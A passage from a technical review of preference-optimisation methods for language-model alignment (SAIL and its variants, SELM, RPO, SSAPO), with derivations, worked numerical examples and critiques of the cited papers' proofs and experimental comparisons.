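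The upper-level objective must also not change when the same constant is added to every reward for a prompt, because the policy does not determine that constant. This condition fails if engineers penalise large rewards, fit the reward model to numerical ratings, or compare responses to different prompts. β log Z(x) would then no longer cancel, and they would have to learn a separate number for each prompt alongside the policy.

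### Why other bi-level problems rarely allow it

Ding and colleagues note that this connection between the levels does not hold for all bi-level problems. The substitution removes the leader's variable by inferring it from the follower's best response. This works only if every follower choice in the search is a best response to some leader choice, all leader choices that produce the same response have the same value for the leader, and the inverse mapping has a usable formula.

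Stackelberg's duopoly meets these conditions. In the earlier example, the follower's best reply to an output of x is y = (12 − x)/2, so x = 12 − 2y. Substituting this into the leader's profit, x(12 − x − y), gives (12 − 2y)y, which depends only on y. Its maximum is 18 at y = 3, the same solution as before.

Tuning a regulariser does not meet these conditions. The leader chooses one number, the strength of the regulariser, and the follower trains a network with perhaps a million weights. As the strength varies, the trained weights trace out a curve, and almost no other weights are a best response to any strength. An engineer who searched over all weights would be fitting the network to the validation set.

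Salas's example fails for a different reason. The follower picks y between 0 and 1 to minimise −xy, so it picks y = 1 for every positive x. This means y does not determine x, but the leader's cost |x| + y still depends on x. In RLHF, rewards that share an optimal policy differ only by constants that cancel from the comparison loss, so the formula can recover any of them without changing the loss.

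### From pairs to rankings

Annotators sometimes rank several responses to a prompt instead of choosing between two. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, extend SAIL to this case. They use the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of the remainder, and so on. For K responses numbered from best to worst,

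P(y₁, …, y_K | x) = ∏ᵢ exp( r(x,yᵢ) ) / Σ_{j≥i} exp( r(x,y_j) )

The product runs over the positions in the ranking. For K = 2 this is the Bradley-Terry model. The reward formula gives exp(r(x,y)) = Z(x)^β · ( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )^β, so at each position Z(x)^β appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels.

In the three-response example, with β = 1 and an even reference policy, the ratios π/π_ref are 2.286 for A, 0.571 for B and 0.143 for C. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is therefore

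2.286/(2.286 + 0.571 + 0.143) · 0.571/(0.571 + 0.143) = 0.762 · 0.8 = 0.61

The rest of the reduction carries over. The two-level problem fits a reward to rankings of K responses drawn from the optimal policy for that reward, and the substitution turns it into a search over θ. If F_θ now denotes the log-likelihood of the ranking, the gradient is

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇F_θ ] + E[ F_θ · ( ∇log π_θ(y₁|x) + … + ∇log π_θ(y_K|x) ) ]

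In the algorithm, the engineer samples K responses in step 2, asks for a ranking in step 3, and includes all K responses in the sampling term. The constant added in step 6 becomes ln K!, because every ranking has probability 1/K! at the start of training.

A ranking carries more information than a single comparison, but a longer list also makes the sampling term noisier. For log-linear policies, Wu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed. This bound grows at least as fast as K⁶, where K is the number of responses in the list, so going from two responses to four multiplies it by 64 or more. The number of samples actually needed may grow much more slowly.

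Wu and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models on responses that the current policy generated and a frozen reward model ranked. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. With 0.6 billion parameters, the model trained on pairs won 7.8% of comparisons and the one trained on lists of four won 5.9%. With 8 billion parameters, the figures were 25.0% and 23.8%. These differences are small, but they are no evidence that longer lists help by themselves. Wu and colleagues suggest that ranking four responses requires the reward model to make finer distinctions, which introduces more errors into the labels.

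## Training with the single-level objective

SAIL's algorithm requires new responses and annotations for every batch. To reduce how many are needed, Ding and colleagues train mostly on a fixed preference dataset, as in offline DPO, and take only some of the training pairs from other sources. An engineer who does this has to choose where the extra responses come from, who or what labels them, what share of the training pairs they make up, and how much weight to give the gradient terms they add.

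### Three sources of training pairs

Ding and colleagues test three variants of SAIL. Each variant's three-letter name gives the sources of its prompts, responses and preferences, in that order. D stands for the dataset, P for the policy being trained, and R for a separate reward model trained beforehand.

| Variant | Who writes the extra responses | Who labels them | Terms added to the DPO gradient |
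|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | Already in the dataset | Policy | Label term |
| DPP | Policy | Policy | Sampling term and label term |
| DPR | Policy | Reward model | Sampling term |

The label term arises because, in DDP and DPP, the labels themselves depend on the policy.

Two settings control how far training departs from DPO. The mixture weight is the probability that a training pair comes from the new source instead of the original dataset, and the coefficient multiplies the added gradient terms. SAIL's exact objective would need a mixture weight of 1, a coefficient of 1, and annotators to label every new pair. The experiments test a much weaker version, because none of the three variants collects new human labels and the best settings had mixture weights of 0.3 or 0.4 and coefficients of 0.2 or 0.3.

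### Self-labelling

A policy can label pairs because its log-ratios imply a reward. Let p be the Bradley-Terry probability, under this reward, that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂. Self-labelling picks y₁ as the winner with probability p and y₂ otherwise. In the running example, a policy that answers A 80% of the time would label A the winner in 80% of mixed pairs.

On average, these labels contribute nothing to the DPO term. F_θ, the log-likelihood of a label, is log p when y₁ wins and log(1−p) when y₂ wins, so the average gradient on the pair is

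p · ∇log p + (1−p) · ∇log(1−p) = ∇p − ∇p = 0

This leaves the label term. Changing θ changes how often each response wins, and the product rule accounts for this with

E[ F_θ · ∇F_θ ] = log( p/(1−p) ) · ∇p

The logarithm is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. Gradient ascent therefore moves p further from one half, making the policy more certain of its implied preferences. This helps if those preferences are mostly right, but if they are wrong, training reinforces the error, with no new human labels to correct it.

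In the running example, a policy trained with DDP at its best settings (a mixture weight of 0.4 and a coefficient of 0.2) answers A 83% of the time instead of 80%. A coefficient of 1 would give 92%. In both cases, the remaining 60% of pairs keep their human labels, which holds the policy near the annotators' preferences. These figures, like the other calculations on the example below, are this report's own.

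If the policy writes and labels every pair and follows the exact gradient, annotators' preferences don't affect the outcome. The policy ends up answering A either 86% or 14% of the time, depending on whether it started slightly above or below 50%.

Later work also uses the implied reward for labelling. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranks the current policy's responses by implied reward, then trains on the ranking with DPO. Because the response with the higher implied reward is always labelled the winner, the DPO term no longer averages to zero, and it too pushes the policy towards certainty. Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025) warn in *SERA* that policies trained on fixed preferences pick up spurious correlations in the data. For example, a policy that has learned to favour long answers would go on labelling long answers as winners.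 Li and colleagues instead handle wrong labels by optimising for the worst case among plausible preferences.

### The 2024 experiments

Ding and colleagues first compared the variants on Qwen1.5-0.5B, using 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. They tried many combinations of the two settings. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with the dataset's preferred responses, and the win rate is the share of the model's responses it judged better. The table shows the best result for each variant, as a change from DPO's win rate.

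| Variant | Win rate (points) | Score from the reward model | Implied reward margin | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | +3.9 | +0.5 | +0.45 | 12% |
| DPP | +11.6 | +3.6 | +0.03 | 86% |
| DPR | +11.4 | +6.3 | +0.03 | 189% |

DDP takes little compute because it generates no text. DPP and DPR both generate responses during training, and DPR also runs a 7-billion-parameter reward model on them.

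The implied reward margin is the gap between the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected responses in held-out data. Ding and colleagues take DDP's large margin and small gain in win rate as a sign of overfitting. A simpler explanation is that the label term widens implied reward gaps whether or not they are correct. DPR's lead on the reward model's score is also unsurprising, because that model labelled DPR's training pairs.

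DPP became unstable and performed worse when the mixture weight went above 0.3 or the coefficient above 0.4. With DPR, more fresh data generally improved performance. This is consistent with self-labelling being the cause of DPP's problems, although DPR's labels are only as good as its reward model.

DPP's gain of 11.6 points is harder to explain, because its fresh pairs contain no outside information about what people prefer. Ding and colleagues suggest that fresh responses and the added gradient together help the policy generalise well. Part of the gain may come from their reporting the best result from a sweep of settings.

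They then used the chosen settings to train two larger models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts. This is a fairer test because they had not used these models to choose the settings. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 10, and a model won when its response scored higher than the dataset's preferred one. MT-Bench is a separate set of 80 multi-turn questions that GPT-4 Turbo scores out of 10.

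| Method | Phi-3 (3.8B) win rate | Phi-3 MT-Bench | Llama-3 (8B) win rate | Llama-3 MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3% | 8.26 | 34.0% | 8.10 |
| DPO | 34.2% | 8.44 | 39.1% | 8.05 |
| DDP | 40.9% | 8.15 | 36.4% | 8.08 |
| DPP | 46.7% | 8.55 | 50.4% | 8.33 |
| DPR | 42.3% | 8.37 | 47.2% | 8.61 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that all three variants improve on DPO. The win rates support this for DPP and DPR, but DDP did worse than DPO on Llama-3. On MT-Bench, both DDP and DPR scored below DPO on Phi-3. The MT-Bench differences are at most about half a point, and the paper does not report how much they would vary between training runs.

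### The missing comparison

In the SAIL abstract, Ding and colleagues claim a significant improvement over "state-of-the-art iterative RLHF methods", but their experiments compare SAIL only with offline DPO and the starting models. They left iterative DPO and PPO out of the main baselines because of the compute these methods require. They presented the work at an ICML workshop in 2024, and no later version appears to add these baselines.

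Iterative DPO is the most important comparison here because it also trains on fresh responses. Training on fresh responses could work better than training on a fixed dataset even if the sampling term were useless. A direct test of the two-level argument would train two methods on the same prompts, fresh responses and labels, with the sampling term in only one of them.

The code in the paper's appendix makes such a test more important. The division that gives the sampling term the wrong sign also makes it about 200 times too small for a response with a log-probability of −200. If the experiments used this code, the gains of DPP and DPR probably came from the fresh pairs.

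### When is there a single peak?

The 2024 paper also left open whether training on the SAIL objective converges. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for log-linear policies. It assumes that the policy's feature vectors ψ have length at most 1 and that every change in θ affects the policy to at least some minimum degree.

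They look for regions where the SAIL objective J is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards by at least some amount μ > 0 in every direction. Such a function has only one peak. Strong concavity also implies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which PARL's proof assumes for the follower. For J, the condition is

‖∇J(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ · ( J* − J(θ) )

where J* is the highest value of J in the region. If μ is 0.1 and the squared gradient has fallen to 0.02, J must be within 0.1 of its highest value.

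Wu and colleagues' first theorem gives J this property as long as

β · ‖θ − θ₀‖ < 0.174

where θ₀ denotes the parameters of the reference policy. This is a very small region. The features of two responses can differ by at most 2, so implied reward gaps within it are at most 0.35, and the policy cannot predict a preference stronger than 59% to 41%. In the running example, annotators prefer A 80% of the time, so a policy that matched them would lie well outside.

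The proof also appears to contain a sign error. It splits the second derivative of J into four parts, one of which weakens the concavity. The proof correctly bounds this part as negative but later treats it as positive, and the figure of 0.174 depends on this step. With the sign corrected, the bound on the curvature is proportional to −(2βB + e^(2βB)), where B is the distance from θ₀. This is negative at every distance, so the argument no longer establishes concavity anywhere.

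A small change to the running example shows that the theorem itself is false. Suppose the reference policy answers A 10% of the time instead of 50%, with β = 1 and the same annotators. At the start of training, the second derivative of J with respect to the log-odds of A is +0.041, so J curves upwards there. As the policy moves towards A, it predicts mixed pairs better and also produces more of them, and the two effects compound. With the original 50/50 reference policy, J is concave as long as the policy answers A between about 40% and 85% of the time.

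### Adding a reverse-KL penalty

To make J concave over a larger region, Wu and colleagues subtract a penalty:

J_γ(θ) = J(θ) − γ · E[ KL( π_ref ‖ π_θ ) ]

This method, SAIL-RevKL, uses a reversed KL penalty. The usual RLHF penalty, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), averages over the policy's own responses. The reversed version averages over the reference policy's responses, so it becomes large when the policy stops giving answers that the reference policy would give. For log-linear policies, the reversed penalty is convex in θ, and subtracting enough of it makes the objective concave over any bounded region around θ₀.

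This part of the argument still holds after the sign correction, but it needs a much larger penalty. In the corrected proof, γ has to be above 4 even for a tiny region. The published formula allows a smaller γ, but with γ = 0.1 it raises the limit only from 0.174 to about 0.184. Covering a policy with the true reward gap in the running example would require γ to be at least 8.7.

Once J_γ is strongly concave, Wu and colleagues can bound how many samples training needs. If a gradient step takes θ outside the bounded region, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest point inside. Getting J_γ within ε of its highest value in the region takes on the order of (1/ε) · log(1/ε) samples, so halving ε slightly more than doubles the number. Bringing the average squared gradient below ε, with an adjustment at the boundary, takes about 1/ε² samples. Without the penalty, the same 1/ε² rate holds for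 policies that are not log-linear, but a small gradient does not then guarantee a good policy.

The faster rate also depends on an assumption about L, a smoothness constant that bounds how quickly the gradient can change. Wu and colleagues derive a value of at least 27.7 but find it too large for a useful rate, so they assume a smaller one. Their bound on J_γ shrinks with further training only if L/μ is below about 1.62. A companion theorem on the distance from θ to the optimum does not need this restriction and gives the same rate when the optimum lies inside the region.

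### The bias from the penalty

The penalty also changes which θ is best. Wu and colleagues show that the best θ for J_γ lies within γG/μ_γ of the best θ for J, where G bounds the gradient of the KL term and μ_γ is the minimum curvature of J_γ. The resulting loss in J is at most proportional to (γ/μ_γ)². Reducing γ cannot make this bias arbitrarily small, because below some threshold J_γ is no longer concave over the region and the bound does not apply.

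In the running example, SAIL without the penalty already falls short of the annotators' 80%, and the penalty increases the shortfall.

| γ | Probability of A at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 1 | 59% |
| 8.7 | 52% |

The smallest γ for which the published formula covers the true reward gap is 8.7. At that value, the policy has learned almost nothing from the annotators, because the penalty makes the optimum easy to find by moving it close to the starting point.

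### The gradient in the algorithm

The convergence proofs assume that the gradient computed from each batch is an unbiased estimate of ∇J_γ, meaning it equals ∇J_γ on average. Since the policy generates the pairs, ∇J_γ includes the sampling term, and Wu and colleagues include it when they analyse the curvature. However, their algorithm samples the responses, computes the loss on the labelled pairs, and differentiates only that loss and the penalty, so its gradient includes the DPO term but omits the sampling term.

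As written, the algorithm is therefore online DPO with a reverse-KL penalty, and the guarantees for J_γ do not apply to it. It also converges to a different policy. In the running example with γ = 0.1, it ends at 74% A, while the maximum of J_γ is at 69%. Omitting the sampling term brings the policy closer to what annotators prefer in this example, because the term moves the policy away from their preference. Adding it would make the algorithm match the proof but lose this advantage.

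### Results with the penalty

Wu and colleagues tested SAIL-RevKL on four simulated robotics tasks against plain SAIL and PEBBLE, the alternating method also used as a baseline for PARL. They report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the variation between training runs. SAIL-RevKL scored higher than both on every task, with d between 0.35 and 0.58 against PEBBLE and between 0.09 and 0.87 against SAIL. They say the results are averaged over multiple random seeds, but not how many. With five seeds per method, d would have to be about 1.5 to reach the usual 5% level of significance.

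The language-model experiments used the same three base models as the 2024 paper. GPT-4 again compared each response with the dataset's preferred one. The mean score difference is negative when the dataset's responses scored higher on average.

| Dataset and model | DPO win rate | SAIL win rate | SAIL-RevKL win rate | SAIL mean score difference | SAIL-RevKL mean score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
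| PKU-SafeRLHF, Qwen (0.5B) | 26% | 29% | 43% | −2.00 | −0.89 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen (0.5B) | 0% | 1% | 3% | −2.11 | −1.30 |
| UltraFeedback, Phi-3 (3.8B) | 11% | 15% | 30% | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3 (8B) | 22% | 23% | 34% | −0.70 | −0.23 |

The penalty raised the win rate every time, but on Phi-3 it worsened the mean score difference. Plain SAIL tied 60% of its comparisons on that model and lost 25%, while SAIL-RevKL tied 40% and lost 30%. The penalty reduced ties and increased both wins and losses.

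Plain SAIL beat DPO by only 1 to 4 points in these experiments. In 2024, DPP and DPR had beaten DPO by 8 to 13 points on the two larger models. The smaller gain weakens the evidence that SAIL itself is a large improvement, though it is not a failed replication, because the setups differ. Wu and colleagues did not include iterative DPO or PPO either.

These models had many trainable layers, so Wu and colleagues also ran a version closer to their theory, training only the final linear layer. Even this version is not exactly log-linear over whole responses, because a language model normalises its probabilities separately at each token. On UltraFeedback, the best penalty raised the win rate over plain SAIL from 1% to 4% on Qwen, from 16% to 23% on Phi-3 and from 5% to 13% on Llama-3. The loss rate on Phi-3 also rose, from 40% to 43%.

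Better curvature is unlikely to explain the gains, although Wu and colleagues see these results as support for their account of the penalty. The largest γ in this experiment was 0.1, which by their formula hardly enlarges the concave region. The penalty has the same gradient as supervised fine-tuning on the reference policy's responses, so it may instead have helped by keeping the policy close to a model that already wrote reasonable answers.

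## Optimistic and worst-case versions of the single-level objective

SAIL-RevKL subtracts the term KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) to make the SAIL objective easier to optimise. The same term appears in two-level problems where the choice of reward is deliberately biased. Adding it makes the method optimistic, favouring rewards that predict a large improvement over the reference policy, while subtracting it makes the method pessimistic, discounting high rewards that the data do not support.

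Both methods depend on how much a policy could gain over the reference policy under a given reward r:

V(r) = max over π: E_π[ r(x,y) ] − E_ref[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Without the reference policy's average reward as a baseline, an optimistic leader could raise V forever by adding a constant to every score, which comparisons cannot detect. The other two terms have a maximum of β log Z(x), and writing r in terms of its optimal policy π_r gives

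V(r) = β log Z(x) − E_ref[ r(x,y) ] = β · KL( π_ref ‖ π_r )

In the running example, V at the true reward gap is 0.223, which is the optimal policy's objective value of 0.916 minus the reference policy's 0.693.

### Optimism about untested responses

Ordinary online training samples from a policy that maximises the current reward estimate, so it may keep producing similar responses and never try better ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, address this by fitting the reward with a bonus for the value it makes possible:

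maximise over r: −L(r) + α · V(r)

L is the Bradley-Terry log-loss on the comparisons collected so far, and α > 0 sets the strength of the optimism. If two rewards fit the data equally well, the leader chooses the one under which a policy could do better. The policy then generates responses that score highly under this reward, and new comparisons show whether the optimism was justified.

Substituting the policy for the reward gives the single-level objective of their method, SELM:

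minimise over θ: L_DPO(θ) + αβ · E[ log π_θ(y|x) ], with y drawn from π_ref

The added term lowers the likelihood of responses that the reference policy would give. Each round's comparisons stay fixed while the policy trains on them, so the gradient has no sampling term.

This objective may have no finite optimum. In the running example, with training only on mixed pairs, setting α = 0.2 raises the probability of A from 80% to 88%. At α = 0.4 or more, the bonus outweighs the evidence for B, and the probability of A approaches 100%. Zhang and colleagues' theory avoids this by bounding the policy's log-ratios, |log(π/π_ref)| ≤ R_max.

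Another calculation made for this report tests whether the bonus shifts probability toward untested responses. It adds a response C that annotators have never compared with A or B, gives each response a probability of one third under the reference policy, and keeps β = 1. The comparisons then determine only the ratio of A's probability to B's. For a small α and a loose bound on the log-ratios, the exact optimum puts nearly all the probability on C, as expected from an optimistic objective.

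Gradient descent from the reference policy instead lowers the probability of C, the untested response. If each response has its own logit, the bonus changes that logit in proportion to π_θ(y) − π_ref(y), so it amplifies changes the policy has already made. DPO raises A's logit and lowers B's by the same amount, which by itself reduces C's probability from 33% to 29%. The bonus then reduces it further. A neural network shares parameters between responses and may behave differently, but the objective alone does not ensure that training finds the untested response.

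Zhang and colleagues argue that the bonus steers the policy away from responses with low implied reward. Their theorem shows that the reference policy minimises a KL-regularised version of the implied reward, whichever policy defines that reward. This holds even for a policy people would dislike, so the theorem is not evidence that the responses SELM favours are good.

### Testing SELM against iterative DPO

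The regret guarantee concerns an idealised version of SELM. Regret is the total shortfall, over all rounds, between the learned policy's KL-regularised objective and the best possible one. After T rounds it is at most of order

√( d · exp(2R_max) · T · log(|Π|/δ) )

where d measures the difficulty of the learning problem, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the average regret. But if R_max is 10, the exponential factor alone multiplies the bound by about 22,000, and the last step of the proof appears to give the square of that factor. The proof also keeps the reference policy fixed, whereas the printed algorithm replaces it every round.

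In the version that Zhang and colleagues ran, the current model writes one response to each prompt. PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter ranking model, ranks it with the two responses already in the dataset, and the best and worst become the new training pair. They trained two models on UltraFeedback for three rounds, and one of them, Zephyr, first went through a round of standard DPO. The baseline, iterative DPO, used the same procedure without the bonus. The SAIL experiments lacked a baseline of this kind. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

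| Round | Zephyr 7B, iterative DPO | Zephyr 7B, SELM | Llama-3 8B, iterative DPO | Llama-3 8B, SELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 20.5% | 30.9% | 31.1% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 21.8% | 33.9% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 24.3% | 33.2% | 34.7% |

Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 16.2 points for Zephyr over its supervised fine-tuned starting model, but iterative DPO accounts for 14.2 of them. SELM's advantage appears only in the third round. This may be because optimism needs several rounds of feedback to help, but a lead of 1.5 to 2 points is weak evidence for that. On MT-Bench, SELM led by 0.15 points on Zephyr and 0.07 on Llama-3. The bonus adds almost no computation. With α = 0.0001, SELM behaved much like iterative DPO, and a large α made it less effective.

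### Pessimism when the data are fixed

If no new comparisons will be collected, overestimates of a response's quality go uncorrected. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) illustrates the risk with three responses, a, b and c, and a single comparison in which a beat b. Any policy that splits all its probability between a and c, in whatever proportion, minimizes the DPO loss. A policy that answers a half the time and c half the time therefore minimizes the loss even if c is the worst of the three.

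Their remedy makes the policy the leader and has it face an unfavourable reward:

maximise over π: min over r: η · ( E[ r(x,y) − r(x,y') ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ) + L(r)

Here y comes from π and y' from a baseline policy π_base, and η > 0 sets the strength of the pessimism. The follower looks for a reward under which π does badly compared with the baseline, while L(r) penalizes departures from the data. This penalty leaves the follower little freedom where data are plentiful, but it can assign low rewards to responses that annotators have never compared without increasing L(r).

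The usual substitution does not apply yet, because it requires the policy to be the follower. Liu and colleagues therefore exchange the max and the min, so that the reward leads and the policy replies with π_r. The policy's best value is again β log Z(x), and rewriting r in terms of π_r leaves

minimise over θ: L_DPO(θ) + ηβ · E[ −log π_θ(y'|x) ], with y' drawn from π_base

The second term is an ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO). Other researchers had already added such a loss to preference training, and this derivation gives a reason for it. In the three-response example, if the baseline's response is a, the added loss makes the policy always answer a.

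### When the order of max and min can change

Unlike in Conitzer's two-by-two game, where the outcome depended on which player led, the order makes no difference here if the objective is concave in the policy and suitably convex in the reward.

The objective is concave in the policy when the policy can be any distribution over the responses that the reference policy can give. Expected reward is then linear in π, and the KL penalty makes the best reply unique, so the two orders give the same policy, not just the same value.

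Liu and colleagues assume that the set of reward models is compact and that the objective is "convex-like" on it. This means that for any two rewards and any averaging weights, the set contains a third reward whose objective is, for every policy, no higher than the weighted average of the other two objectives. Any convex set of rewards, such as linear reward models with bounded weights, has this property because the log-loss is convex in r and the rest of the objective is linear.

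Otherwise, the gain can depend on whether the policy or the reward leads, as a small example shows. Suppose only two rewards are possible, one that gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, and one that does the reverse. Both fit the data equally well, the baseline chooses each answer half the time, and we ignore the KL penalty. If the policy leads, its best option is also to choose each answer half the time, which guarantees a gain of 0 over the baseline. If the reward leads, the policy can choose the higher-scoring answer and gain 0.5. Adding a third reward that gives both answers 0.5 removes this difference, because choosing that reward limits the gain to 0 in either order.

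Neural reward models generally do not form a convex set, because a network of a given size cannot always reproduce the average of two others. A neural policy also cannot represent every distribution. The equivalence therefore motivates RPO for language models but is not guaranteed to hold.

When the conditions hold, the expected true reward of RPO's policy falls short of any chosen competitor's by at most on the order of 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The data need to cover the competitor's responses but not every bad response. The constant in this bound grows with (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward.

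Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two 7-billion-parameter models, using the dataset's preferred responses as the baseline and η = 0.005. GPT-4 preferred RPO's responses to DPO's 56% of the time on one model and 54% on the other. Each figure comes from 150 examples and has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither is clearly different from 50%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% on the first model, and from 15.4% to 15.5% on the second. RPO also kept the likelihood of preferred responses well above DPO's during training, as expected, because its loss directly rewards that likelihood.

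### Why the signs are opposite

If RPO uses the reference policy as its baseline, its added term equals η · V(r) apart from a constant. SELM and RPO then differ only in whether the reward player's objective favors a high or low V. The table shows how this difference affects the probability of A in the running example when training uses only mixed pairs.

| Weight (α or η) | Optimism | Pessimism, reference policy as baseline | Pessimism, preferred responses as baseline |
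|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 77% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 75% | 80% |
| 0.4 | Approaches 100% | 71% | 80% |

Using the preferred responses as the baseline leaves the result at 80%, because A is preferred in 80% of comparisons. RPO is therefore less conservative with this baseline than with one based on the reference policy, at least in this case.

Optimism makes sense when the engineer can collect new comparisons on the responses the policy now favours. If a response is overrated, the policy produces a few poor samples, and the new labels lower its estimated reward. With a fixed dataset, the error would remain in the final model, so pessimism is safer.

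SAIL-RevKL raised win rates in online training, where optimism should work better under this rule, even though its penalty is the pessimistic term with the reference policy as baseline. This may be partly because a model labelled the preferences, so a response that exploits the labeller's errors keeps winning however often the policy tries it.

### An adversarial preference distribution

SELM and RPO bias the choice of reward. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models*, make the preference data themselves the opponent. The policy leads, and the follower replies with the worst distribution of comparisons near the observed one, P̂:

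maximise over π: min over P with W(P, P̂) ≤ ε: E_P[ log σ( r_π(y_w) − r_π(y_l) ) ]

The implied reward r_π is β log(π/π_ref), as in DPO. W is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. A Wasserstein ball is the set of distributions within distance ε of a given distribution.

The effect of the ball depends on what the follower moves. The general theory defines distributions over pairs of responses, but the algorithm represents each comparison by its margin, the difference in implied reward between winner and loser. Moving a margin by some amount changes its log-loss by at most the same amount, so the follower can raise the average loss by at most ε. If margins can take any value, it can get as close to ε as it likes by moving a tiny fraction of them very far. The exact reduced objective is then

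minimise over θ: L_DPO(θ) + ε

The extra ε is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the same as DPO's. This is an original calculation. It implies that any benefit of the algorithm over DPO on the same pairs comes from its approximations or from limits on the margins. If the follower instead changes the responses themselves, the added loss can depend on the policy.

Chu and colleagues prove that their policy's regret is at most 2L_R ε for any distribution in the ball. Regret is the gap in expected log-likelihood between a policy and the best policy for that distribution, and L_R bounds how fast a policy's expected log-likelihood can change as the distribution moves. DPO satisfies the same bound because it is the best policy on the observed data, and moving to another distribution in the ball can raise another policy's expected log-likelihood by at most L_R ε and lower DPO's by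 at most the same amount.

The paper nevertheless claims an advantage over DPO, based on a lower bound of L_R(δ − 2ε) on DPO's regret at distance δ. This bound cannot hold for every distribution at that distance. In the running example, adding pairs of identical responses changes the distribution but leaves DPO's policy optimal, so its regret is zero. The claimed advantage also requires δ > 2ε, while the upper bound for the new method covers only distances up to ε. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the NeurIPS version of the same work, keeps the regret bound in its abstract but no longer contrasts it with DPO's regret.

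### Training from 2,000 labelled pairs

The practical algorithm, SSAPO, starts with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, about a thirtieth of the dataset. Chu and colleagues describe these labels as human, although UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4. In each of three further rounds, the policy writes responses to new prompts and ranks them itself. SSAPO then approximates the log-loss with a few straight lines, finds a worst-case distribution separately for each group of 100 comparisons, and uses these distributions to reweight the training pairs.

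The main baseline is SPA, an earlier self-labelling method by Kim and colleagues (2025) that starts from the same amount of labelled data.

| Method | Mistral 7B, length-controlled win rate | Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | Llama-3 8B, length-controlled win rate | Llama-3 8B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the labelled pairs | 9.0% | 6.81 | 20.6% | Not reported |
| SPA | 15.4% | 6.94 | 21.9% | 7.86 |
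| SSAPO | 24.4% | 6.68 | 33.3% | 8.03 |

The win rates, again from AlpacaEval 2.0, are much higher than SPA's on both models, but on MT-Bench the Mistral model scored below even plain DPO. An ablation on Mistral isolates the effect of the worst-case reweighting. With reweighting turned off (ε = 0), the length-controlled win rate was already 19.8%. It rose to 24.4% at ε = 0.01 and fell back to 19.8% at ε = 0.1. Reweighting accounts for about half of the 9-point lead over SPA, and probably less, because the reported result is the best of five radii on the same benchmark.

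Performance also varied with the choice of labelled pairs. Across three sets, the length-controlled win rate stayed between 22.4% and 23.8%, but the uncorrected win rate ranged from 24.5% to 32.9%. In a separate test, going from 100 to 300 comparisons per group raised the length-controlled win rate from 13.7% to 17.0%, but increased the solver's running time from 45 to 630 minutes.

### Uncertain labels inside SAIL

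SSAPO's follower changes a distribution of comparisons that stays fixed during each policy update. The oracle-robust method of Li and colleagues instead keeps SAIL's policy-dependent sampling and treats only the labels as uncertain. The "oracle" is whatever supplies the preferences, whether annotators or a reward model. For every pair, the true probability that y₁ beats y₂ may differ from the oracle's by up to ρ:

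| P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) − P*(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) | ≤ ρ

P* is the oracle's preference probability. Li and colleagues assume that ρ is small enough to keep every probability strictly between 0 and 1.

The worst case has a simple formula. Let h be the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, log(π_θ/π_ref), so that the implied reward gap is βh. The expected log-loss on a pair is linear in the preference probability, and raising that probability by ρ changes the loss by −ρβh. The adversary therefore moves the probability by the full ρ against whichever response the policy favours, which adds ρβ|h|. Averaging over pairs gives

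L_robust(θ) = L_SAIL(θ) + ρβ · E[ |h| ], with both responses drawn from π_θ

This decomposition is exact for any policy with well-defined likelihood ratios. Li and colleagues need log-linear policies only for the convergence result described earlier. In the running example, ρ = 0.1 has the same effect as lowering the preference for A from 80% to 70%, so the optimum falls from SAIL's 72% to 67%, which is further from the annotators' actual preference.

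The penalty also removes any incentive to learn a preference weaker than 50% plus ρ, because the worst case for such a preference includes a tie. This may explain the results of the paper's experiment, which used 12 candidate responses per prompt, a log-linear policy with seven parameters and a deliberately biased oracle. The figures below are for ρ = 0.075, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Method | Loss under the unbiased oracle | Loss under the worst-case oracle | Average of \|h\| |
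|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 0.6923 | 0.6960 | 0.4928 |
| Robust SAIL | 0.6931 | 0.6932 | 0.0025 |

The loss of 0.6931 is ln 2, which is the loss of a policy that has not moved from the reference, and the robust policy's average |h| is only 0.0025, so it has barely moved. Li and colleagues describe the result as a small loss of fit in exchange for much lower sensitivity to the oracle, but the policy is insensitive to wrong labels because it has learned almost nothing from any labels. An untrained copy of the reference policy would also have beaten SAIL on the worst-case loss.

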